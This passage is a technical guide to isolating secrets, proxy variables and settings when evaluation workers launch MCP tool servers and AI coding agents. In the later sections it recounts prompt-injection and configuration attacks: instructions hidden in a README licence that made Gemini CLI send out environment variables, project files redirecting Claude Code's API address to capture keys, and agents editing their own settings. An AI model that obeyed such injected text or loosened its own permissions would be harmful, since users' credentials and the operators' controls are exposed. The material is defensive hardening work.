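  "command": "/opt/tool-servers/tracker/bin/tracker-server",
  "args": [],
  "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "$TRACKER_TOKEN" }
}
```

The dollar sign makes the client look up the value in its own environment, so the file contains the variable's name but not the secret. If the variable isn't set there, Gemini CLI passes an empty string. The server may then start normally and fail only when it tries to log in, so a worker should check that the token exists before launching anything.

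Without HTTPS_PROXY and NO_PROXY, the server may also be unable to reach the tracker on a network that requires a proxy.

### How common secrets in the environment are

Most tool servers need a credential, usually supplied through an environment variable. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a survey by Astrix, a company that sells security products for AI agents, which used a language model to classify the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories. Astrix found that 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which typically stay valid for a long time, and 8.5% used OAuth, a login method that can issue short-lived tokens with limited permissions. Among servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

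These figures are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real tool server, so the percentages seem to describe fewer than 4,000 servers, not the 5,200 in the headline. Astrix also favoured repositories with many stars. Skverer says the language model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials, and it couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of them. A README can also omit login methods that the code supports. Still, the finding that API keys usually arrive through the environment fits MCP's advice to developers of stdio servers. The more recent count by Hush Security covered credentials written into configuration files, so it can't show whether Astrix's percentages have changed.

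Astrix released a tool called MCP Secret Wrapper alongside the survey. It fetches a secret from a cloud vault when the server starts and puts it in the server's environment, which keeps the secret out of the configuration file. Skverer's claim that this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is overstated, because the server still holds a readable copy. He acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't reduce what a secret permits or how long it stays valid.

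Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported in April 2025 that many tool servers took long-lived keys from plain-text configuration files. On macOS, the permissions on Claude Desktop's configuration file let every account on the computer read it, unless a parent folder blocked access. Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs with similar permissions, and those logs could include keys that users had typed into the chat. A community server for the design tool Figma saved its token to a file that other accounts could read and, with some system settings, also change. An attacker who replaced the token could make the victim save work to the attacker's Figma account.

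Trail of Bits recommended OAuth where the service supports it, and otherwise the operating system's encrypted credential store. As a last resort, it said users could restrict permissions on the files that hold the keys. That keeps out other accounts, but a stdio tool server runs under the user's account and can still open the files. If one file contains keys for ten servers, each of those servers can read all ten keys, even if the client carefully filters the environment variables it passes to them. Replacing the keys with references such as `$TRACKER_TOKEN` avoids this, unless the server can open another file that contains the real values.

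### What scrubbing misses

Name patterns miss some secrets and match some harmless variables. In an example from Gemini CLI's manual, a server receives a database address from a variable called DB_CONNECTION_STRING. Such addresses often contain a password, but the name contains none of the six suspicious words. GIT_AUTHOR_NAME, which sets the name on a developer's commits, is harmless but matches because it contains AUTH. Checking values can catch secrets that have a recognisable format, but it can't distinguish an ordinary password from other text.

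Filters can also remove variables that programs need. Gemini CLI's filter removed TERM and COLORTERM, and programs with a terminal interface no longer worked properly, so in February the developer deadsmash07 (2026) submitted a fix. When a needed variable is missing, adding its name to the server's entry is better than turning the filter off altogether, as users may be tempted to do.

Filtering environment variables doesn't stop a server from reading credential files. HOME gives the path of the user's home directory, which can contain saved logins. Codex can store its own credentials there in `~/.codex/auth.json`, and Gemini CLI keeps tokens for remote tool servers in `~/.gemini/mcp-oauth-tokens.json`. Even without HOME, a program can ask the operating system for the account's home directory. GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS usually holds the path of a credential file. Removing the variable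 hides the path, but a server that finds the file can still open it.

The server may also be able to read the client's own environment. The client needs its credentials to call the language model, so it can't delete them. On Linux, a process can often read the starting environment of other processes under the same account through `/proc`, a set of virtual files that describe running processes. When scrubbing is on, Claude Code runs shell commands in a separate process namespace, which hides the machine's other processes from those commands. Anthropic describes this protection only for shell commands, so an operator shouldn't assume that it covers stdio servers. Running the server under another account or in a sandbox prevents it from reading the client's environment this way.

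Filtering at launch also does not control what the server passes on. The server's child processes normally inherit its whole environment, including TRACKER_TOKEN. If the entry starts a package runner such as `npx`, the runner receives the token first, and so does any installation script it runs for a dependency. This is another reason to install the server in advance, without the token. A container limits inheritance because Docker passes it only the variables named in its launch command, even if the Docker command itself received many more.

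A server can still obtain tokens that the client withheld if it starts a shell that loads them from a startup file. For example, Anthropic tells users who want to set a variable in every session to add it to `~/.bashrc`, which Bash reads when it starts in certain modes. In Codex, setting `allow_login_shell = false` stops the agent's shell tools from using login shells, which read the user's startup files. Keeping tokens out of those files solves the problem for tool servers as well.

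A server that receives only the environment variables it needs can still expose the one secret among them. Programs sometimes print their settings when they crash, and a client may save a server's error output to a log. Trend Micro, which published *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, found in earlier research that credentials from environment variables appeared in logs, memory dumps and published container images. Logs need the same access limits as the secrets that might appear in them.

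The agent may also be able to bypass the filter. If its shell tool inherits the full environment, injected text can lead the model to read a token there and pass it to a tool server as an argument. Researchers at the security firm Tracebit demonstrated a related attack on Gemini CLI, using a vulnerability that Google has since fixed. According to SC Media, they hid instructions inside a long software licence in a project's README file, which led the client to run commands that sent environment variables to an outside server. The worker should therefore give the agent's shell only a short list of variables as well.

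### Variables that change which code runs

Some variables are dangerous because of what they make a program do. PATH, for example, lists the directories the system searches, in order, for a program called by name. Anyone who can write to an early directory can put a program called `npx` there, and the client will run it instead of the real one. The frozen entry avoids this when starting the server because it gives the program's full path, but if the server later calls `git` by name, the system searches PATH again.

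On Linux, LD_PRELOAD names a code library that the system loads into a program before the program's own libraries. NODE_OPTIONS adds command-line options to programs that run on Node.js, which many tool servers use, and one of those options loads an extra file at startup. Both variables have legitimate uses in debugging and monitoring, but they also let someone run their own code inside a server without changing its files, so checking those files against the hashes in a lock file wouldn't detect the added code.

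A denylist for secrets lets both variables through because their names and values don't look like credentials. The Python kit's default list leaves them out, but an entry's `env` field can add them or replace PATH. An approval dialog that shows only the command and its arguments would not show such a change, but Belt's hash of the whole entry would detect it. Whoever reviews an entry should read its `env` field as carefully as its command.

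Environment variables can affect the client in the same way, before it starts any server. If `CLAUDE_CODE_SHELL_PREFIX` is set, Claude Code puts another program in front of the shell commands it starts, including those that launch stdio servers. Anthropic intends the variable for logging and auditing, but anyone who can set it can choose a program to run each time Claude Code starts one of these commands.

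These variables can come from settings files as well as the shell. Claude Code copies the `env` block of its settings into its own environment, replacing values from the shell, and applies changes during a session when somebody saves the file. One of these settings files is part of the project, and every developer gets it through source control. Claude Code ignores certain variables in project files, and Codex ignores project settings that would redirect credentials to another address. An evaluation worker can avoid depending on these exceptions by starting the client with a short, fixed environment and loading settings only from files that the tasks can't change.

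## Proxy variables and how to keep them to one process

The issue-tracker server now starts with PATH, HOME and TRACKER_TOKEN, but without the four proxy variables, which specify where the outbound proxy is and when to bypass it.

| Variable | What it holds |
|---|---|
| HTTP_PROXY | The proxy for addresses that begin with `http://` |
| HTTPS_PROXY | The proxy for addresses that begin with `https://` |
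| ALL_PROXY | The proxy for any kind of address that has no variable of its own |
| NO_PROXY | A comma-separated list of hosts to contact directly |

The variable's name indicates the destination's protocol, and the prefix in its value indicates the protocol used to connect to the proxy. For example, HTTPS_PROXY is often set to a value like `http://proxy.example.com:8080`, which means that the program connects to the proxy over plain HTTP to reach encrypted sites.

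### How an HTTPS request passes through a proxy

For an `http://` address, a program sends its whole request to the proxy, which can read and change it. For an `https://` address, the program first uses CONNECT, an HTTP command for opening a tunnel. A request from the issue-tracker server would go like this:

1. The server reads HTTPS_PROXY and opens a connection to the proxy.
2. It sends `CONNECT tracker.example.com:443`, along with the proxy user name and password if the variable contains them.
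3. The proxy checks whether it allows that host and port, looks up the host's network address and connects to it.
4. The proxy replies with a success code and from then on copies data in both directions.
5. The server and the tracker set up encryption through the tunnel, and the server sends its request, including TRACKER_TOKEN.

The proxy can read the host name, the port and the amount of data, but not the token. The proxy's own password is sent unencrypted in step 2 if the proxy's address begins with `http://`. The server doesn't look up the tracker's network address itself, so it can work on a machine that can't look up outside names.

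### Four cases

Proxy variables work only if each program or library reads them and uses the proxy. The operating system doesn't enforce them, so a malicious server can connect directly. Only network rules that let the process reach the proxy and nothing else prevent this. The table assumes that the proxy is reachable and allows the destination.

| Proxy variables | Direct route | Program that follows the variables | Program that ignores them, or host in NO_PROXY |
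|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Open | Uses the proxy | Bypasses the proxy |
| Present | Closed | Uses the proxy | Fails |
| Absent | Open | Bypasses the proxy | Bypasses the proxy |
| Absent | Closed | Fails | Fails |

The setup is easiest to misjudge when the proxy variables are set but a direct network route is also open. The proxy's log fills with traffic, so an operator may assume that it records everything.

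Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands sets the proxy variables and blocks direct network connections. On Linux, the sandbox runs each command in a separate network namespace that has no link to the real network. On macOS, the system's sandbox blocks connections except the one to the proxy. Tools such as curl, npm and Git over HTTPS work once the user has allowed the host they connect to. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the variables, so they fail even when the host is allowed. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, such as `ping`, can't leave the sandbox.

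The error message helps show why a connection failed. If a program uses the proxy but the host it requests isn't allowed, the user gets a prompt or the program gets a 403 response. A program that ignores the proxy reports something like "Network is unreachable" or a failed name lookup, and allowing more hosts won't fix it. Adding the host to NO_PROXY won't fix it either, and will break programs that were reaching the host through the proxy, because they will then try a direct connection, which is blocked.

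The same product can handle proxy settings differently on different operating systems. In Cowork, part of Claude Desktop, the sandboxed shell follows the operating system's proxy settings on macOS and Windows. On Linux, according to Anthropic, the shell receives no proxy settings and its commands connect directly.

MCP's Python and TypeScript SDKs leave the proxy variables out of a server's environment. If the worker can connect directly, the issue-tracker server therefore bypasses the proxy without an error. Otherwise, the server fails. Claude Code passes the variables to its local servers by default but runs them outside the shell sandbox, so they can connect directly wherever the machine allows it. Craft, which makes another agent application, tells users that its proxy settings don't apply to stdio servers.

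The operator can put the variable in the server's entry. In Gemini CLI's format, with an invented variable for the proxy's address, the `env` field could look like this:

```json
"env": {
  "TRACKER_TOKEN": "$TRACKER_TOKEN",
  "HTTPS_PROXY": "$TRACKER_PROXY",
  "NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY": "1"
}
```

The last line matters only if the server runs on Node.js.

### Which programs read the variables

No standard fixes how programs interpret these variables, so two servers with identical environments can take different routes.

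| Program or library | Reads the variables | If upper and lower case differ | What `example.com` in NO_PROXY covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Yes, but `http_proxy` only in lower case | Lower case wins | The host and its subdomains |
| Python's `urllib` | Yes | Lower case wins | The host and its subdomains |
| Node.js | Only after someone turns this on | Lower case wins | That exact host |
| Go's `net/http` | Yes, except ALL_PROXY | Upper case wins | The host and its subdomains |
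| Java's standard clients | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The lower-case rule for `http_proxy` comes from CGI, an old way of running scripts on web servers. The web server turned each header of an incoming request into an environment variable beginning with `HTTP_`, so a visitor could set `HTTP_PROXY` for the script by sending a header named `Proxy`. curl's *Proxy environment variables* attributes many security problems to the upper-case form. On systems where variable names are case-insensitive, curl also accepts `HTTP_PROXY`.

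In Python, Requests and HTTPX follow the proxy variables by default, while aiohttp does so only if the programmer sets an option. Go programs read the variables once, at their first request, and ignore later changes. Java takes its proxy settings from its own properties, such as `https.proxyHost`, which are usually set on the Java command line.

Node.js follows the proxy variables only if you set `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` or pass the `--use-env-proxy` flag. `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` works for the `http` and `https` modules starting in versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0, and for `fetch` starting in 22.21.0 and 24.0.0. A library that supplies its own connection settings can still bypass the proxy. These details matter for the many tool servers that start through `npx`.

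A NO_PROXY entry for a whole network also may not work in every program. curl has accepted the form `192.168.0.0/16` since version 7.86.0, and Go accepts it too, but the Node.js guide lists only ranges such as `192.168.1.1-192.168.1.100`. Listing each full host name is tedious but works in every program here that reads the variable.

mkw reported in *Add proxy support for HTTPS_PROXY/https_proxy environment variables* that mcpc, a command-line client for MCP, could not connect to remote tool servers from inside Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox had set `https_proxy` correctly, but MCP's TypeScript SDK uses Node's `fetch` by default, which ignored the variable and tried to look up the remote server's name directly. The lookup failed with the error `ENOTFOUND`, which suggests a mistyped host name or a broken name server and doesn't mention a proxy. The test machine ran Node.js 20, so setting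 `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` would not have helped.

A pull request with the same title fixed this by giving the kit a `fetch` function that sends requests through the proxy whenever `https_proxy` or `HTTPS_PROXY` is set. In March 2026, Jan Curn committed a later change, *Added support for HTTPS_PROXY / HTTP_PROXY / NO_PROXY env vars*, which extended support to the other two variables. Both changes apply only to mcpc's own connections to remote servers. A stdio server that mcpc starts makes its own requests, so the server's developers have to add proxy support separately.

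### Passwords in proxy addresses

If a proxy requires a login, the username and password usually go in its address, as in `http://user:password@proxy.example.com:8080`. Special characters need encoding, so `p@ss` becomes `p%40ss`. Claude Code supports this form, but Anthropic advises against writing passwords into scripts. Anthropic suggests a separate gateway for NTLM or Kerberos, two login systems common in companies.

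Any server that receives a proxy address containing a password can log in to the proxy as the worker, and it can do more damage if the password also opens an employee's company account. The first fix in mcpc wrote the whole proxy address, including any password, to the debug log.

There are two good ways to avoid sharing the worker's password. The operator can create a proxy account that only the issue-tracker server uses and that can reach only the tracker. Alternatively, a small relay on the worker can hold the real password, and the server can connect to it at an address such as `http://127.0.0.1:8080`. Craft recommends one such relay, cntlm, for proxies that require NTLM. Other processes on the worker may also be able to use an open relay, so it should restrict who can connect and which destinations they can reach. A separate account is simpler if the proxy supports one.

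### Certificate variables

Some company proxies decrypt traffic to inspect it. After CONNECT, the proxy answers in the tracker's place with a certificate it made itself. The server accepts this certificate only if it trusts the company's certificate authority, which signs such certificates. If it does, the proxy can read TRACKER_TOKEN.

Programs look for trusted certificate authorities in different places. Claude Code uses both its bundled list and the operating system's store, although npm installations need Node.js 22.15 or later to read the store. Node.js uses only a bundled list by default. Claude Code may therefore work behind a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic, while a Node.js tool server it starts fails with a certificate error.

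For a Node.js server, the operator can set `NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA=1` to add the system's certificate store, or point `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to a file of additional certificates. `SSL_CERT_FILE` sets the certificate file for programs built on OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Node.js may also read it on Linux when the system store is enabled. Because `SSL_CERT_FILE` usually replaces the default file, the new file should include the public authorities' certificates as well as the company's. An older guide by Anthropic set both `SSL_CERT_FILE` and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to the same file. *The Upstream Proxy*, a blog post by oldeucryptoboi, lists `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` for Python's Requests library and `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` for curl.

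None of these variables holds a secret, but they still deserve a reviewer's attention because someone who can set both the proxy and the trusted certificates for a server can read its encrypted traffic. Setting NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED to 0 also stops certificate errors, but only by turning off the check, so any machine on the route could then impersonate the tracker.

### Localhost traffic

The name `localhost` and the address 127.0.0.1 refer to the machine that uses them. If a program sends a request for 127.0.0.1 to a proxy on another computer, the proxy tries to connect to the service on its own machine. Agents often depend on local services, such as a tool server listening on a local port or a browser the agent controls.

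A user of Google's Antigravity, an agent-based code editor, described this kind of failure in *[Bug] Browser agent fails with 502 Bad Gateway when system proxy*. The browser was ready on port 9222 of the user's Mac, but the request went to the system proxy, which returned an error. The user blamed Node.js for reading the Mac's proxy settings but ignoring the list of exceptions. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the Node.js guide doesn't describe it reading system settings. The editor or one of its libraries may have passed the proxy on.

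Claude Desktop keeps its agent's local requests off the proxy by setting NO_PROXY to `localhost,127.0.0.1,::1,.local`. The list needs both the name and the addresses because many programs compare the host as text, without resolving it. Go always contacts local addresses directly, but Craft warns that its application doesn't and tells users to list them in NO_PROXY.

Bypassing the proxy for localhost doesn't always let a program reach a local service. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own private localhost, so it can reach servers it started but not a database running outside the sandbox on the same machine. Anthropic suggests running commands that need such a service outside the sandbox, which removes all of the sandbox's limits on them. For a third-party program, it is safer to keep the sandbox and allow access through the proxy to only that service's port.

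### A sandbox proxy behind a corporate one

A sandbox may have its own proxy on a corporate network that already requires one. Claude Code chains the two. The sandboxed command connects to Claude Code's local proxy, which checks the host against the user's allowed domains and then opens a tunnel through the corporate proxy. HTTPS_PROXY therefore holds the corporate proxy's address, possibly with a password, in Claude Code's own environment, and the local proxy's address in the command's environment.

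Claude Code's proxy normally looks up each allowed host and refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, because a harmless-looking name could otherwise reach a service on the user's machine. It skips this check for connections chained through a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy does the lookup and therefore has to refuse such addresses itself.

An organisation can also replace Claude Code's proxy with its own by setting a port number. Anthropic warns that the allowed domains, approval prompts and local-address check then no longer apply to traffic sent through the replacement. Claude Code also stops forwarding that traffic to the corporate proxy, so the replacement has to both filter and forward it. If the organisation only needs to get through a corporate proxy, setting HTTPS_PROXY for Claude Code is better because it keeps Claude Code's checks in place.

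### Keeping a setting to one launch

If an evaluation worker runs two tasks in two threads of one Python process, the threads share environment variables, so a change by either thread affects both.

1. Thread A needs a special proxy for its task and sets HTTPS_PROXY in the process's environment.
2. Thread B copies the environment and starts its own issue-tracker server with the copy.
3. Thread A finishes and restores the old value.
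4. Thread B's server keeps using A's proxy, which is still in its own copy.

B's server now holds A's proxy password, and its requests appear in A's logs. If somebody shuts down A's proxy after the task, B's server loses its connection for no visible reason. The fault depends on timing, so it may appear in one run in fifty and be hard to reproduce. It can also distort results, because the agent in thread B loses marks for a tool failure it didn't cause.

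The Python kit's allowlist would prevent this leak. But developers often pass a copy of the whole environment when a server lacks some variable, which brings the leak back. Restoring the variable quickly makes the leak rarer but doesn't prevent it. A lock that lets only one thread launch a server at a time protects the servers, but not other requests that thread B makes from the same process while the variable is set.

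The better repair is to leave the shared environment alone and build a separate dictionary for each launch:

```python
# Copied once, before any thread starts
BASE = {name: os.environ[name] for name in ("PATH", "HOME")}

def launch(command, extra):
    env = {**BASE, **extra}
    return start_process(command, env=env)

# Thread A
launch(tracker, {"TRACKER_TOKEN": token_a, "HTTPS_PROXY": proxy_a})

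# Thread B
launch(tracker, {"TRACKER_TOKEN": token_b})
```

Here, `start_process` must treat `env` as the server's complete environment. MCP's C# SDK doesn't do this by default, so B's server could still inherit A's proxy setting. Even if B sets `HTTPS_PROXY` for its own server, curl, Python and Node.js will use an inherited `https_proxy` instead if one remains.

Node.js has a function that makes the same mistake easy. According to Node.js' *http.setGlobalProxyFromEnv*, it changes the proxy for all of a process's standard web requests and returns another function that restores the earlier settings. It also replaces any connection settings that other code had installed. The reference page for Bun, another JavaScript runtime, also titled *http.setGlobalProxyFromEnv*, recommends calling it before any requests and not in the middle of them. A worker with overlapping tasks can't easily do that.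 For `http` and `https` requests, Node.js also lets a program attach a proxy to a single connection agent, the object that manages a group of connections, which keeps the proxy setting within one task.

A shared process can cause this even without threads. In Claude Code, one supervisor process per user runs all the background agents, and it inherits the environment of whichever terminal starts it first. If a developer exports HTTPS_PROXY in one terminal, the agents get it only if that terminal started the supervisor. Anthropic recommends putting the variable in the user's settings file instead, which applies the same proxy to every session. That works for an employee on a company network, but it can't give two test tasks different proxies.

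The place where somebody sets a proxy determines how far the setting reaches and how long it lasts.

| Where the proxy is set | What it affects | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary for one launch | That server and its child processes | When they exit |
| The client's own environment | The client and later servers that inherit from it | When the client exits or changes it back |
| `export` in a terminal | Programs started from that terminal afterwards | When the terminal closes |
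| `git config --global http.proxy` | Git commands under the same account | When somebody removes it |
| `npm config set https-proxy` | npm commands under the same account | When somebody removes it |

The Git and npm commands write to files in the home directory, so they also affect processes that start with a clean environment. They don't help the issue-tracker server reach the tracker, because npm's setting applies to package downloads, not to requests from the server that `npx` starts afterwards.

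### Variables that redirect API traffic

Some variables change a request's destination. Claude Code sends its model requests to the address in ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which companies use to route them through their own gateways. An ordinary proxy only carries an encrypted tunnel, but a server at a redirected address decrypts the requests and can read the credential in them. An attacker who points the variable at their own server therefore doesn't need to install a certificate on the user's machine.

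A project's settings file could set this variable for everyone who opened the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that Claude Code applied it and sent several requests, each containing the user's full API key, before the user had answered the prompt about trusting the folder. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by holding back all API requests until the user accepts the prompt. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists version 2.0.65 as the first with the fix and shows a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which GitHub assigned.

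That score seems low for teams, because Anthropic lets several API keys share a workspace and its file storage. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that one stolen key gave access to files colleagues had uploaded. The service blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, so they had Claude make a copy and downloaded that.

The fix doesn't cover folders that the user already trusts. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) reports tests from July 2026 in which Claude Code 2.1.220 applied a redirected address from a trusted project's settings without asking again. Trusting a folder also extends trust to the folders inside it. In scripted mode, which has no trust prompt, the redirect worked even in a folder that Claude Code had never opened.

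Backslash Security sells security products and ran the tests itself, but its results are consistent with Anthropic's description of folder trust, which Breen reported for tool servers. Anyone holding the forwarded sign-in token could use the model, upload files and start sessions as the user, but could not create new API keys. Anthropic rated the report "Informative". It reasoned that anyone who can set variables in the user's own shell already controls the machine, and Backslash Security agrees. A file that arrives with a routine update is different, because its author may control nothing else on that machine.

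Backslash Security proposes a prompt that names the destination before Claude Code sends a credential to an unusual address. Most people rarely change this address, so the prompt would seldom interrupt them. An evaluation worker has nobody to answer the prompt, and setting the variable in the shell isn't reliable because project settings can replace it. According to Anthropic, a value in managed settings, which an administrator controls, overrides the same variable in project files. An administrator can therefore set the worker's address there.

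Anthropic has since limited some uses of these variables. From version 2.1.196, Claude Code disables its Remote Control feature when the address points anywhere but Anthropic's API. According to an Anthropic release note, the company's gateway also now ignores inherited base-address variables when it forwards requests to three cloud services. An administrator who wants another address must set it in the relevant service's configuration, so a stray variable can no longer redirect the traffic.

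Proxy and certificate variables, when set together, can also redirect Claude Code's connection. To prevent this, some Claude Desktop sessions ignore them in a project's settings files. But in local desktop sessions where the user signs in through claude.ai, any settings file can set them unless the launch environment already has a value. Anyone reviewing a project's settings should therefore look for all three kinds of variable.

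Tool servers can have the same weakness. If the issue-tracker server read the tracker's address from a variable such as TRACKER_URL, anyone who could change that variable could have TRACKER_TOKEN sent to their own server. The operator should write the address into the tool server's entry, next to the token, and allow the tool server to connect only to that host.

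## Leaving the user's own configuration unchanged

A script that needs a setting for one run shouldn't change user-level configuration, meaning settings in a person's home directory that apply to all of their projects and later sessions. The easiest way to give the client the issue-tracker server's entry and settings would change it, because it involves writing them into a file the client already reads, such as `~/.claude.json` for Claude Code or `~/.codex/config.toml` for Codex. Git, npm and the shell have similar user-level files, including `~/.gitconfig`, `~/.npmrc` and `~/.bashrc`.

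An entry added to the user's configuration for one test task also starts the tracker server in later sessions, even in unrelated projects, until someone removes it. In those sessions, the server runs outside Claude Code's shell sandbox, with the user's full access.

The change can also affect sessions that are already open, because Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits without a restart, according to Anthropic. Restoring the file afterwards doesn't fully undo this. Anthropic says that if the script added an environment variable and then removed it, running sessions keep the variable until someone restarts them.

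Parallel runs can overwrite each other's changes:

1. Run A saves a copy of the settings file and adds its server.
2. Run B saves a copy, which now includes A's server, and adds its own.
3. Run A finishes and restores its copy, which removes B's server while B is still working.
4. Run B finishes and restores its copy, which puts A's server back for good.

If two runs write at the same moment, they can also leave a file that isn't valid JSON. A scripted Claude Code run prints an error and exits if `~/.claude.json` is invalid, but it skips an invalid `~/.claude/settings.json` and continues without any restrictions the user wrote there.

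### Passing settings on the command line

Claude Code accepts settings for one session through `--settings`, as a file or as JSON text. If several places set the same value, Anthropic gives this order, starting with the strongest:

1. Managed settings
2. The `--settings` option
3. The project's local file, `.claude/settings.local.json`
4. The project's shared file, `.claude/settings.json`
5. The user's file, `~/.claude/settings.json`

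The user's settings file has the lowest precedence, so a value that a script writes there may not take effect. An `env` block passed through `--settings` is also more reliable than a variable set in the shell, which a settings file can override.

Claude Code still loads the user's settings files when `--settings` is used. Any key that `--settings` doesn't set keeps its value from those files, and Claude Code merges most lists instead of replacing them, so a command the user once allowed stays allowed. The `--setting-sources` option addresses this by controlling which of the user, project and local files Claude Code loads.

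Claude Code's `--mcp-config` option loads tool servers from a file or from JSON text, and `--strict-mcp-config` ignores those configured in `.mcp.json`, `~/.claude.json` or a plugin. Codex and Git each have a `-c` option that sets one value for one command. None of these options should contain a secret, because other processes on the machine can often read a program's command line.

### Temporary directories

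Some programs need a file, or write their own records as they run. An environment variable can point them to a temporary directory.

| Variable | What it replaces | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR | `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json` | Project files and managed settings |
| CODEX_HOME | `~/.codex` | Project files and machine-wide settings |
| GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL | `~/.gitconfig` and `~/.config/git/config` | The machine-wide file and the repository's own `.git/config` |
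| NPM_CONFIG_USERCONFIG | `~/.npmrc` | The project's `.npmrc` and the machine-wide file |
| XDG_CONFIG_HOME | `~/.config`, for programs that follow this convention | Settings that a program keeps elsewhere |
| HOME | The home directory, for programs that read this variable | Programs that ask the operating system for the account's home directory |

CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR separates most logins as well as settings. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its login in a file inside that directory. On macOS, it keeps a separate entry for each configuration directory in the Keychain, the system's encrypted credential store. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, however, when a user signs in to the Claude Console without creating an API key, Claude Code stores that login outside the directory, so two sessions with different directories can still share it.

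Changing CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR also doesn't stop Claude Code from editing the user's global Git ignore file. The first time Claude Code writes a project's local settings file, it may add an entry for that file to the global ignore file. Anthropic says Claude Code finds the ignore file through Git's configuration or XDG_CONFIG_HOME. Choosing "don't ask again" in one project can therefore add a line to a file that affects every repository.

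A temporary HOME redirects this write and many others, unless XDG_CONFIG_HOME or Git's settings point back to the real directory. It can also prevent Git from finding the user's name for commits and other programs from finding their saved logins and caches. OpenSSH ignores HOME and looks for keys in the account's real home directory. A temporary HOME prevents accidental changes by programs that follow the variable, but it doesn't confine a hostile server.

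An empty configuration directory also lacks the user's protections, such as a rule against reading files that contain passwords, so any restriction the run needs has to go into `--settings`.

### Project files

A setting in a project file affects only that project, but it remains after the run ends. Colleagues may receive it through source control, and it can appear in the changes an evaluation is supposed to grade.

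Project files don't fully separate parallel runs either. Developers often give each agent its own Git worktree, an extra working copy of the same repository. Anthropic says that on macOS and Linux, Claude Code normally keeps the local settings file for all worktrees in the main checkout. An approval saved by one agent can therefore apply to the others. Project files suit settings that everyone on the project should have, and settings for a single test rarely fit that description.

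### A launch for one session

The following Python script starts Claude Code with the issue-tracker server and nothing from the user's configuration. `task_folder` is the folder for the test task.

```python
import json, os, subprocess, tempfile

servers = {"mcpServers": {"issue-tracker": {
    "command": "/opt/tool-servers/tracker/bin/tracker-server",
    "args": []
}}}

with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as run:
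    for name in ("home", "config", "tmp"):
        os.mkdir(f"{run}/{name}")

    env = {
        "PATH": os.environ["PATH"],
        "HOME": f"{run}/home",
        "CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR": f"{run}/config",
        "CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR": f"{run}/tmp",
        "ANTHROPIC_API_KEY": os.environ["MODEL_API_KEY"],
        "TRACKER_TOKEN": os.environ["TRACKER_TOKEN"],
    }

    subprocess.run([
        "claude", "-p", "List the open issues about login",
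        "--mcp-config", json.dumps(servers),
        "--strict-mcp-config",
        "--setting-sources", "user",
        "--allowedTools", "mcp__issue-tracker__search",
        "--no-session-persistence",
    ], env=env, cwd=task_folder)
```

The script defines the server only on the command line and supplies the token only through the environment. `--setting-sources user` skips the project's settings files, and the user's settings come from the new, empty directory. That directory has no saved login, so the script supplies an API key, which Claude Code always uses in scripted mode. `--allowedTools` is necessary because nobody is there to approve the search. Managed settings still apply.

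In scripted mode, Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds by default for servers passed this way. If the tracker server takes longer to start, the agent may begin the task without it, so a slow worker may need a higher `MCP_TIMEOUT`.

By default, Claude Code saves a transcript of each session and keeps it for 30 days. Anthropic warns that these transcripts are plain text and include any credential that a command printed. The `--no-session-persistence` flag turns transcripts off, and `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR` puts Claude Code's temporary files where the script will delete them.

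The run can still leave traces. Python won't delete the temporary directory if the script is killed. The agent can change files in the task folder, and any changes to the tracker's issues remain. The server also inherits the model key, and a malicious server could copy it or write to the account's real home directory. Comparing hashes of the user's configuration files before and after a trial run is an easy way to catch programs that ignore the temporary directories.

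### When an agent edits its own settings

The reasons a launch script should avoid lasting changes to user-level settings also make those changes useful to an attacker. For example, a server entry like the one in OX Security's Windsurf attack can keep working after the user closes the malicious page or deletes the project the entry came from.

Telling an agent not to change its settings won't reliably stop it from doing so. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats instructions as advisory, unlike permissions, sandboxing and operating-system isolation.

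Claude Code's shell sandbox, which is off by default, blocks writes to four groups of paths listed by Anthropic, even inside folders where commands may otherwise write.

| Where | What the sandbox protects | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| The working folder and the folders above it | `.mcp.json`, Claude Code's settings, and its folders for skills, agents, commands and hooks | Grant permissions, or add a program that Claude Code runs |
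| The working folder only | Shell startup files, `.gitconfig`, `.vscode`, `.idea`, and the hooks and configuration in `.git` | Run code when the user next opens a shell or editor or uses Git |
| The top level of the working folder | `HEAD`, `objects`, `refs` and `config` | Make Git treat the folder as a repository and follow settings planted there |
| `~/.claude` or its replacement | Most of the folder's contents, along with `~/.claude.json` and the stored login | Affect every project |

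Granting write access doesn't lift this protection. For example, if an operator lets sandboxed commands write anywhere in the home directory because a build tool needs it, the sandbox still blocks changes to `~/.claude/settings.json`. Otherwise, a command could edit that file to give itself more permissions. The only way to turn the protection off is to disable filesystem isolation.

The home directory normally isn't writable, which keeps `~/.bashrc` and `~/.gitconfig` safe. Granting a tool write access to the whole directory would expose both files, because the sandbox protects files with those names only in the working folder. Operators should therefore grant access only to the folder the tool needs.

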